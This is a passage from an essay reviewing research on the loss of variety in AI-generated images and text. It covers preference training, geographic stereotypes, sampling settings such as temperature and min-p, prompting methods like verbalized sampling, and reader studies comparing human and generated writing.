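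| Trained with a corrected scorer | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the score most also lost the most variety, and Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage. Chen and colleagues blame the scorer, which rates smooth, glossy pictures higher than people would. Adding the word "realistic" to the request lowered a glossy picture's score, so they trained a general correction based on that effect. The corrected version scored higher than the original FLUX on preference and had more variety on all three measures. So preference training can preserve a model's variety, but it reduces variety when a developer optimizes heavily for a flawed score.

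Chen and colleagues' 3,200 prompts each ask for something specific, such as a particular style or type of face. Their test therefore shows whether a model can still produce varied pictures when asked, not how varied its pictures are when the user leaves the choice open. *DIMCIM* (2025) measures these two abilities separately and finds a trade-off between them among leading models. Chen and colleagues compare models only with one another, so their figures don't show how any of the models compares with human illustrators.

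### Generated sets beside real photographs

Photographs are the most common human baseline for images. To measure variety, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, matched each generated picture to the most similar real photograph in the training data and counted how many different photographs were matched. After adjusting for how well real pictures do on the same test, they found that no model exceeded 77% of the variety of its training data. These research models had no preference training and generated images from a category label or no prompt at all, so preference training can't explain the whole shortfall.

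In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open image models, released between 2022 and 2025, each generate 100,000 pictures of 200 kinds of object. They trained classifiers on the pictures and tested them on real photographs. A classifier trained only on clean, well-lit dogs should struggle to recognize a muddy one. Newer models matched their prompts better, but classifiers trained on their pictures did worse. In a related test of finding objects in photographs, training on real pictures gave a score of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022 and 3.1 for Qwen-Image from 2025.

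Reduced variety explains only part of this decline, since fine textures also became less realistic. Coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one similar generated picture, measures variety more directly. When the prompt was only the name of the object, many of the worst-performing models produced pictures that covered only a small part of the range of real photographs. Coverage rose sharply when the prompts were two- or three-sentence descriptions of real photographs. As with the scientific abstracts that Xie and Xie had ChatGPT rewrite, much of the recovered variety came from the people whose work the prompts described.

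Newer models don't always produce less varied images. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, had people compare sets of eight images from five models and judge, for example, which set showed apples in more colours. Across 24,591 judgments, people rated Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, which were among the newest models, the most varied. The study included none of the older open models that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested, and variety in a single attribute such as apple colour is a different measure from how much of the range of real photographs a model covers. So the evidence for a steady loss of variety comes mainly from open models.

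Albuquerque and colleagues also found that asking raters which set of images is more varied, without naming a feature, gives unreliable answers. On test cases with a known answer, raters asked this way were right about 30% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. With sets of eight, naming the feature raised this to 53%, and having raters count its variations first raised it to 78%. The right answers depended on the feature, so the low figure reflects the vagueness of the question as much as any weakness in the raters. An impression that generated images all look the same is weak evidence until someone says which features are alike.

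Automatic scores have limits too. The most popular is the Vendi score, which *T-DIG* (2026) describes as the effective number of distinct images in a set. With the best choice of embeddings, it matched the human raters' judgments in about 65% of comparisons.

Models can produce some of the missing variety without retraining. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) changes the sampling procedure, which made pictures from Qwen-Image and Sana 1.5 more varied with only a marginal change in how well they matched the prompt. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) tests its method on three models, including FLUX.2-klein, and gets better pictures than two earlier methods at the same level of variety.

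### Stereotyped places and people

A narrow set of pictures can do more harm when it is meant to represent a country. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures with four open models, using prompts of the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria" for ten everyday things in 16 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered questions about each picture, such as what kind of road it showed, and its answers matched those of crowdworkers on 86% of a sample.

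In the generated images, about 77% of cars in Nigeria were on dirt or gravel, while 85% of those in the United States were on paved roads. In images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 on a five-point scale of apparent wealth, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53.

A figure like 77% isn't enough to show distortion, because many Nigerian roads are unpaved. But Basu and colleagues also measured variety, using a rescaled effective number that is 0 when the answer is the same for every picture and 1 when all the answers are equally common. They applied it to GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by people around the world.

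| Variety of | Generated pictures | Real photographs (GeoDE) |
|---|---|---|
| The object itself | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The background | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Real photographs were about a third more varied on both counts. The gap is large enough to matter, but GeoDE isn't a random sample of life in each country, and its photographs were only slightly more varied in apparent wealth than the models' images.

The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, produced the most varied objects. FLUX.1-dev avoided much of the contrast between rich and poor countries by making nearly everything look new. Its pictures averaged 4.73 out of 5 for upkeep, with a variety score of 0.15. A model's pictures can therefore become less stereotyped about countries while also becoming more alike.

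Generated images of people also lack variety when the prompt names an occupation. Dombrowski and colleagues report that image models asked for "a teacher" mostly produce images of women. Across a set of such terms, the models scored around 50% for gender variety, which is what a model would score if it represented one gender perfectly and left out the other.

### A hundred rounds of pictures and captions

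Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied sameness in images in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a short description. Another model, LLaVA, then described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Each run lasted 100 rounds. They ran 100 starting descriptions, chosen to be as different as possible, at each of seven LLaVA temperatures evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.3, for 700 runs in all.

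One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. It moved on to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into twelve groups:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
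- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- palaces
- villages and pastures
- dramatic landscapes and animals

They call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the descriptions change more from round to round, but the runs ended in much the same places.

The drift is real, but the count of twelve groups is less reliable. When Hintze and colleagues grouped the descriptions for each temperature separately, they got about 15 to 20 groups each time, more than the twelve they got for all 700 together. A combined set can't contain fewer kinds of picture than any of its parts, so the count depends heavily on the sorting method. Several groups are also very broad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the runs reached nearly identical pictures.

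The loop also greatly magnifies the bias in any single picture, because small biases accumulate. Suppose that in each round 5% of the pictures without a lighthouse gain one and 1% of the pictures with a lighthouse lose it. Starting from no lighthouses, 5% of the pictures have one after the first round, 38% after ten and 83% after a hundred. A user who asks for one picture has only a 5% chance of getting a lighthouse. The experiment is still good evidence of which way the models are biased, and of what could happen if companies let models work on each other's output unsupervised.

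The 50-word limit makes this worse because each round discards details that must be invented in the next. Guidance probably contributes too. Hintze and colleagues kept the software's default guidance scale of 7.5. On that scale 1 means no guidance, so 7.5 corresponds to a *w* of 6.5 in the formula above.

Repeating the experiment with every pairing of four image models and four captioning models again produced clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, while the choice of image model explained only 0.2%. Much of the drift may therefore come from generating text rather than images, which would fit with Hamilton and Mimno's finding that half of the stories they collected contained lighthouses.

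Hintze and colleagues did not test a chain of people for comparison. They cite experiments going back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in 1932, in which people who passed along stories or pictures from memory also drifted toward what was familiar. A chain of human illustrators and caption writers would probably drift too, though nobody knows how fast or whether it would converge on the same subjects, such as lighthouses.

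### The same brief for people and a model

The fairest test gives people and a model the same task, because photographs on the internet weren't made in response to a brief. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (2025), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues gave 27 visual artists and 26 other people twelve abstract shapes. The participants imagined pictures based on each shape and drew one of them. A version of Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuned on the human drawings, worked from the same shapes, with either a basic prompt or one that included a participant's idea.

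255 people rated the pictures on qualities such as originality and vividness, without knowing their source. The artists' drawings scored highest, and the model's pictures from the basic prompt alone scored lowest. When the model was given a person's idea to draw, its pictures did not differ significantly overall from the non-artists' drawings. Much of the model's deficit was therefore in its ideas rather than its drawing.

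This comparison is of rated creativity, though, so it doesn't show whether the model's pictures were more alike. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) does measure similarity, but all its pictures are generated. Artists, laypeople and a GPT model wrote prompts for the same creative task, and the pictures from one artist's prompts had an average similarity of 0.63. GPT's pictures were more alike by 0.07, while laypeople's were about as varied as artists', so people bring some variety to the prompt even without artistic training.

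None of these studies measures how much pictures vary when many people answer the same open request, the image equivalent of asking a thousand people for a metaphor about time. Rondini and colleagues have 53 people's drawings for each of twelve shapes, so someone could sort those by idea and calculate the effective number of ideas. Comparing them with the model's pictures would favor the model, because it was trained on the drawings.

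## Can temperature, sampling rules or prompts restore variety?

Users can't retrain a finished model, but they can change their prompts. Many services and all open models also let them change how the software samples from the model's probabilities. Temperature is the best known of these sampling settings, and people often describe it as the creativity control.

### What temperature does

Before the software turns the model's scores for the candidate tokens into probabilities, it divides each score, *z*, by the temperature, *T*:

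probability of a token = exp(*z*/*T*) / sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens.

This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, the metaphors for time get the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. Dividing each by their total gives the last row of the table. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are squared instead.

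| Temperature | River | Thief | Glacier | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 2.7 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the metaphors by probability. As the temperature falls toward zero, the model gives the river metaphor every time. As it rises, the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary move closer together, including those of tokens that would make no sense.

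### The most probable text is unusual

A low temperature favours the likeliest words, but that does not make the writing typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The likeliest run of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Any particular run with 90 heads and 10 tails is less likely still, but there are about 17 trillion such runs, and together they have a probability of 13%. Almost every run contains some tails, so the likeliest run is atypical.

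Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) made this point for text in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. One method they used, beam search, looks for the most probable continuation by keeping the few most probable partial texts at each step (here 32). It soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable. Human writing, by contrast, keeps including words to which the model assigns a low probability.

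### The price of heat

Sampling from GPT-2's full distribution went wrong in the opposite way, turning the unicorn story into a muddle about Bolivian cattle. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up fairly often. Even a small tail matters in a long text. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being senseless, a 500-word text has a 61% chance of containing no senseless words. If each word has a 1% chance, that falls to 0.7%.

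A small increase in temperature can move a model from the first case to the second. Suppose the river, the thief and the glacier share 99.9% of the probability, and 10,000 senseless words share the other 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the senseless words' share to 1.2%, because there are so many of them and each gains proportionally more than the metaphors do. The effective number of metaphors rises only from 2.2 to 2.3. At a temperature of 2, about two thirds of the draws would be senseless.

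Developers therefore usually cut off the tail before the draw. There are three common rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, the glacier disappears.
- Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.8, the river and the thief are enough, and with *p* = 0.95 the glacier stays too.
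- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff in the toy case is 0.06 and the glacier survives. With 0.2 it is 0.12 and the glacier goes.

Sometimes hundreds of words could reasonably come next, and sometimes only one or two could. Holtzman and colleagues objected that a fixed *k* excludes reasonable words in the first situation and admits unreasonable ones in the second. Top-p instead adjusts the number of candidates at each step.

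These rules can only remove options, so none of them adds variety, but they can make a high temperature usable. In the toy case, at a temperature of 2, a min-p of 0.1 removes all 10,000 senseless words and leaves the metaphors with probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

In real distributions, good and bad candidates overlap. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this by taking candidates for the next word of a story from far down the ranking, having the model complete the text from each one, and asking another model whether the result made sense. Senseless candidates appeared near the top, and sensible ones appeared tens of thousands of places down. Across nine models of different sizes and training stages, cutoffs at which 80% of the kept candidates were sensible still excluded many sensible ones. Larger models did only slightly better. This overlap limits how well any rule that keeps only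 the top of the ranking can work, however it chooses the cutoff.

### Heating words doesn't undo the sharpening of whole answers

Because raters like the familiar, preference training can act like a low temperature, raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power greater than 1. A correspondingly high temperature doesn't reverse this, because the software applies it one word at a time rather than to whole answers.

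Suppose a base model starts its answer with "river" or "thief", each half the time. After "river" there is only one way to finish, and after "thief" there are ten equally likely ways. The river answer has a probability of 0.5 and each thief answer 0.05. If training then cubes these probabilities, the river answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as any single thief answer and 100 times as likely as all ten together, so about 99% of answers start with "river".

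A temperature of 3 takes the cube root of each probability, which is exactly the reverse of cubing. But at the first word, the software sees only a choice between "river" and "thief" at 100 to 1. The cube root of 100 is 4.6, so rivers still make up 82% of the answers, not the original 50%. With 100 ways to finish the thief answer, the figure would be 96%. Heating each word leaves a bias toward openings that have few likely endings, and this bias grows with the number of endings that training has suppressed. Flattening whole answers would bring back the original split, but the software would need to know the probability of every possible answer. (A temperature of 3 would also fill a real text with senseless words.)

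### What happened when researchers turned up the heat

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran an early test in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave Meta's Llama 2-Chat the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2. Then 36 people each rated five of the stories against the one the model writes when it always picks the most probable word.

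In a study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, ratings of the stories' novelty rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale for each unit of temperature, or roughly 0.6 over the whole range. Ratings of coherence fell by about 0.5 points over the same range, and temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories seemed. The study used one prompt and one model, now old, and the raters didn't agree very closely. It also kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and coherence would probably have fallen further without that limit.

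D K and Hatzel tested temperature on versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from successive stages of post-training, using the same three-story comparisons as in their main study. Only the version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning responded much. Its second story was the closer match to its first in 99.2% of comparisons at a temperature of 0.2, and in 76.9% at 1. Preference training made the later versions nearly insensitive to temperature, and changing top-p had no consistent effect on any version. The highest temperature they tried was 1, so the results show more about the small effect of lowering the temperature than about the effect of raising it above 1.

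In the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues repeated their test of how similar the models' answers are, with the temperature set to 2 and a min-p of 0.1 to exclude the least likely tokens. Fewer pairs of answers were nearly identical, with similarities above 0.9, but 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. In the 2025 version of the paper, they concluded that a more general solution had to come from training.

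Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule, min-p, is not evidence about other ways of intervening after training, and that the Hivemind study did not test any remedy that changes training itself. They also doubt that min-p increases variety. Its inventors had collected human ratings to support it, but a team that included Schaeffer reanalysed them and found that the original report left out a third of the scores. The reanalysis also found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the trade-off between them.

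These objections are mostly right, but the rerun is still useful evidence. It doubled the temperature as well as changing the cutoff, and the answers were still very similar, as we would expect if adjusting word choices one at a time can't undo what training did to whole answers. Fine-tuning on real survey responses has now brought the variety of models' answers close to that of humans, which strengthens the case for changing how models are trained. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues' remaining worry about sampling is that users have to find the right settings themselves.

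### Asking for something less obvious

A new prompt can change which options are more likely than others, which no temperature can do. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One only added the word "creative", and another asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés. The others asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. They collected 50 answers from each of 15 models for each of 12 topics and compared them with answers to the plain prompt.

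All five rewordings made the answers more varied on most measures, and the poet prompt worked best. It raised one measure, the number of independent directions in which a set of embeddings spreads out, from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 with all the models pooled. Longer answers can't explain this increase, because the poet prompt also produced the shortest answers.

It is less certain that the ideas became more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each answer. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers with no identifiable idea rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Some of the extra variety may therefore be vagueness or unusual wording. Nobody rated the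 metaphors for quality, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred the poet's metaphors.

Telling a model what to avoid has had mixed results. D K and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories from the same prompt, showed each model all the stories so far, and asked for a new story as different from them as possible. The models' stories became somewhat less repetitive but were still much more similar to one another than to people's stories.

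Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied characters' names, where problems are easier to see. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help, and repetition got slightly worse in 13 of the 20. Banning each model's 20 most common names cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but other names began to recur. Gemma started using Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. In the English stories, the share of names that appear in the official American register of names fell from 52% to 20%.

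A more detailed prompt works differently, because it brings in variety from outside the model. The generated stories in this study had to include five given pictures of objects, in order. A companion study found that without the pictures, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%. This fits the earlier evidence from scientific abstracts and photographs, where detailed prompts brought back much of the missing variety. Anyone who needs a lot of texts could therefore have ordinary software draw a setting, an occupation or a metaphor at random and put it in the prompt. If the software drew river, thief and glacier in the same proportions as people use them, and the model followed the prompt, the metaphors would match the human distribution, however little variety the model produced on its own.

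Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that models' final answers in English became more varied when the models did their preliminary reasoning in another language. The gains were larger for languages that the models handle less like English, and combining answers reasoned in several languages increased variety further.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

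The best-tested prompt is verbalized sampling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues noticed that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same coffee joke, in which the coffee tells the police it was mugged. Their remedy is to ask for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that a request for one joke will most likely get the model's most common joke, while a request for five will most likely get five different ones. Asking for probabilities is meant to bring the list closer to the range the base model learned. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones the software computes.

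*Verbalized Sampling* tested this on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each prompt with each method. The table gives the average variety across models, on an embedding scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings 30 readers gave to pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
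| Stories, embedding score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, readers' rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, readers' rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, readers' rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Measured by embeddings, verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a list of answers with their probabilities, gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of asking for one answer at a time. Asking for a list without probabilities accounts for 59% of that gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. When readers judged the variety, the list alone accounted for nearly all of the gain on jokes but almost none on stories, where only the version with probabilities made a visible difference.

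*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, a plain request for all the answers did about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% with verbalized sampling. The smaller Llama 8B covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively. Listing right answers is a different skill from writing poems, so the two sets of results can both be true. The probabilities seem optional, though, while asking for a list reliably helps.

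The effect on quality depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the poems, which averaged somewhere in the 60s. The basic form of verbalized sampling lowered the score by about 4 points for the smaller models and about 3 for the larger ones. When the model reasoned before writing its list, the drop nearly vanished for the small models and became a small gain for the large ones, which also gained the most variety. An AI judge is a weak authority on poetry, but I see no sign in these scores that the extra variety came from bad poems. Users can also ask for answers with probabilities below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied answers.

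One experiment compared the method with real conversations from an existing dataset, in which one participant tried to persuade another to give money to the charity Save the Children. Models played the person being persuaded. At each turn they wrote several possible replies with a probability for each, and software picked one. The simulated donations were closer to the real ones than when the model wrote a single reply. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations, although the simulated people still spoke in more complicated sentences than the real ones.

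Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied the idea to character names. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, and ordinary software draws one. This cut the rate of repeated names by 89%. Adding a count of the names already used, and rejecting the common ones, cut it by 95%, to 0.4%. The names stayed much closer to real ones than with a ban, and 44% of the English ones were in the American register. The procedure uses 3.3 times as many tokens as asking for a story. In a small blind test, three readers, one of them an author of the study, leaned toward the new names as more natural and toward the ordinary stories as more creative, but neither preference was statistically reliable.

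The running count addresses repetition across conversations, which no single prompt can do. A prompt applies to one conversation, so a thousand people who each ask for five jokes about coffee may well get similar lists, even if the jokes within each list are varied. Only someone who handles many requests, such as a publisher or the company that runs the chatbot, can keep that count.

### Has training already removed the variety for good?

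Karouzos and colleagues, who traced the loss of variety through the Olmo 3 models, conclude that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished. But the only inference-time remedy they tried was turning off the model's written reasoning. They generated all text at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which both narrow the output. They used the same settings for the base model, so the comparison between stages is fair, but they did not test a higher temperature or prompts that ask for variety.

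According to *Verbalized Sampling*, its prompting method recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety from a post-trained model. A prompt couldn't do that if post-training had erased the other answers, so many of them must still be in the model, with low probabilities under an ordinary request.

Karouzos and colleagues have a stronger case when it comes to default use. Most people type a plain request and take the first answer, so they get only the variety that training left in the model. As Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, a company could rewrite requests behind the scenes so that users benefit without having to know the technique. The company would have to accept the extra cost and know when variety is welcome, since a person asking for a tax deadline doesn't want five possible answers with probabilities.

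## Is typical work worse work?

More variety is an improvement only if the typical answer was poor. Chiang and Steyerl assume that it was, but this can be checked. Psychologists have definitions and tests of creativity, and several teams have had readers choose between human and generated texts without telling them which was which.

### Novelty and usefulness

Most psychologists use the definition of creativity that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012). An idea is creative if it is both original and effective or, as other psychologists put it, new and useful. The definition excludes a random string of letters because it is useless and a correctly completed tax return because it isn't new.

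By definition, the more typical of two equally effective works is less creative, because it is less new. It isn't necessarily worse to read, though. Someone who wants a detective story for a long flight may be happier with a conventional one.

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind*, distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a fresh metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within the rules of an existing style, as when a composer writes another fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so people can think of things they couldn't have before. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, give Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy and Einstein's relativity as examples of transformational creativity, and note that there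 has been little research on it.

A sonnet can be typical in form and still contain a fresh image, so typical work can be creative in the first two of Boden's three ways, combination and exploration. The third, transformation, can't be typical when it first appears. Nearly all the evidence about language models concerns the first two.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, has turned the standard definition into an argument that language models can never be very creative. Cropley (2025), in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, starts from the way a model completes a phrase. A likely word, such as "mat", fits the sentence but surprises nobody. An unlikely word is surprising but probably doesn't fit. If *p* is the word's probability, its effectiveness rises with *p* and its novelty is 1 − *p*. In the simplest version, effectiveness equals *p*,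 and creativity is the product of the two:

creativity = *p* × (1 − *p*).

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5, because it equals 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)² and a square is never negative. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can’t Match Our Wildest Ideas*, Cropley places this maximum on a standard scale from 0 to 1. He equates it with the boundary between everyday, "little-c" creativity and the "Pro-c" creativity of professionals. In a University of South Australia announcement (2025), he adds that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture that can generate ideas not tied to past statistical patterns.

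The arithmetic is right, but the formula behaves strangely when applied to the metaphors for time:

| Metaphor | Effectiveness (*p*) | Novelty (1 − *p*) | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Glacier | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

It ranks the river, the most hackneyed of the three, as the most creative because it assumes that a word's probability measures its effectiveness. But effectiveness depends on what the writer is trying to do. In a story about a spoiled cat, "throne" may work better than "mat". Banayeeanzade and colleagues found sensible and senseless words mixed together in a model's ranking, so equally improbable words can differ greatly in effectiveness. A word with a probability of 0.01 that fits perfectly would have an effectiveness of 1, a novelty of 0.99 and a creativity of 0.99.

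Even if effectiveness did rise with probability, the ceiling would depend on how it rose. If it rose with the square root of *p*, the maximum would be 0.38 instead of 0.25. The formula also applies to people, since every word a person writes has some probability given the words before it. Keats's lines couldn't score above 0.25 either, so the ceiling doesn't show that machines fall below professionals.

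Applying the score to whole works instead of single words causes another problem. If every word of a 500-word story has a probability of 0.5, each word gets the maximum score, but the probability of the whole story is 0.5⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The story's novelty is then practically 1 and its effectiveness practically 0, so their product is practically 0 whether the story is good or bad.

A work made of likely words can therefore be extremely unlikely as a whole. That doesn't show that the models are original, because nearly every text of that length has unique wording, including the latest story about Elias and his lighthouse. We need readers to judge whether the story is any good, because we can't determine that from its probability.

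### Average faces and easy poems

People often like averages. When Galton made composite portraits of convicted criminals, he noticed that the composites looked better than the individual men. In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), the psychologists Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman did the same by computer with photographs of 96 men and 96 women. Raters found the averaged faces more attractive than almost all the individual ones, and they preferred averages made from more faces.

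But some faces are more attractive than the average one. David Perrett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1994 that raters preferred an average of only the most attractive faces to an average of everyone. Exaggerating the differences between the two averages made the face more attractive still. Averaging removes flaws, so an average face is more attractive than most faces but not more attractive than the best ones.

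In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Elizabeth Miller and colleagues asked people to tell real faces from generated ones. Participants judged white AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real white people. The generated faces were more average and less memorable, and participants seem to have taken averageness as a sign that a face was real. The study measured only how real the faces looked, and it used a generator that is now old.

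The best-known study of this question for text is Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024). They had an early version of ChatGPT write poems in the style of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. Readers who weren't poetry experts correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers rated the generated poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the generated poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

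*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Walsh and colleagues that compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human poems. The GPT poems strongly favoured rhyme, four-line stanzas, iambic metre, the word "we" and a narrow vocabulary. A reader can't see this pattern in a single poem, which may be pleasant, but it makes a large collection monotonous.

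### Trained readers and general readers

A larger experiment with newer models and more demanding judges gave a more complicated result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed individual judgments from the experiment. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed majority verdicts and the readers' reasons, with a smaller panel of general readers.

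The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy. For each author, three writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. Their brief included 20 sample passages, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage by the author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage the writers had to recreate.

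Readers then saw a human passage beside a generated one. In one task they chose the better written passage, and in another they chose the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The table shows how often the majority chose the generated passage.

| Readers and question | Model with the brief only | Model fine-tuned on the author's books |
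|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness to the style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| General readers, closeness to the style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

When the models had only the brief, their prose did badly with experts, much as Chiang would expect, but general readers slightly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the generated prose.

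Majority votes exaggerate a leaning, because three readers who each slightly favor one passage are more likely to choose it by majority than any one of them is alone. In individual judgments, experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage as better written 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. The experts' preference is therefore modest, and it rests on only 30 generated passages, each paired with three human ones. Still, experts and general readers combined preferred the fine-tuned model to the human writers for 28 of the 30 authors.

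The two groups gave different reasons. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, which Wallace is known for. Experts wrote longer explanations and pointed to the narrator's perspective, particular images and over-explanation. They also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and general readers between 0.07 and 0.22 in the 2026 analysis.

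So the general readers' preference is an overall tendency among people who mostly disagree with one another, and it favours text that is easy to read. Experts can also be drawn to such text. When the researchers told 21 of the writers which passages had been generated, one worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and so had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

The fine-tuning removed the assistant's usual manner. Pangram, a detector of generated text, flagged 97% of the passages from models given only the brief and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-made, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés contributed almost nothing.

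A fine-tuned model still samples from a learned distribution, so its output is still typical, but typical of one distinctive author. Marilynne Robinson's typical prose, for example, is unusual compared with most writing. This is a strong reason to doubt that trained readers object to typicality itself. They seem to object to one typical style, the one chatbots learn in post-training. The fine-tuning result is also hard to reconcile with Cropley's view that expert-level work needs a new architecture, since fine-tuning changed the training and kept the architecture.

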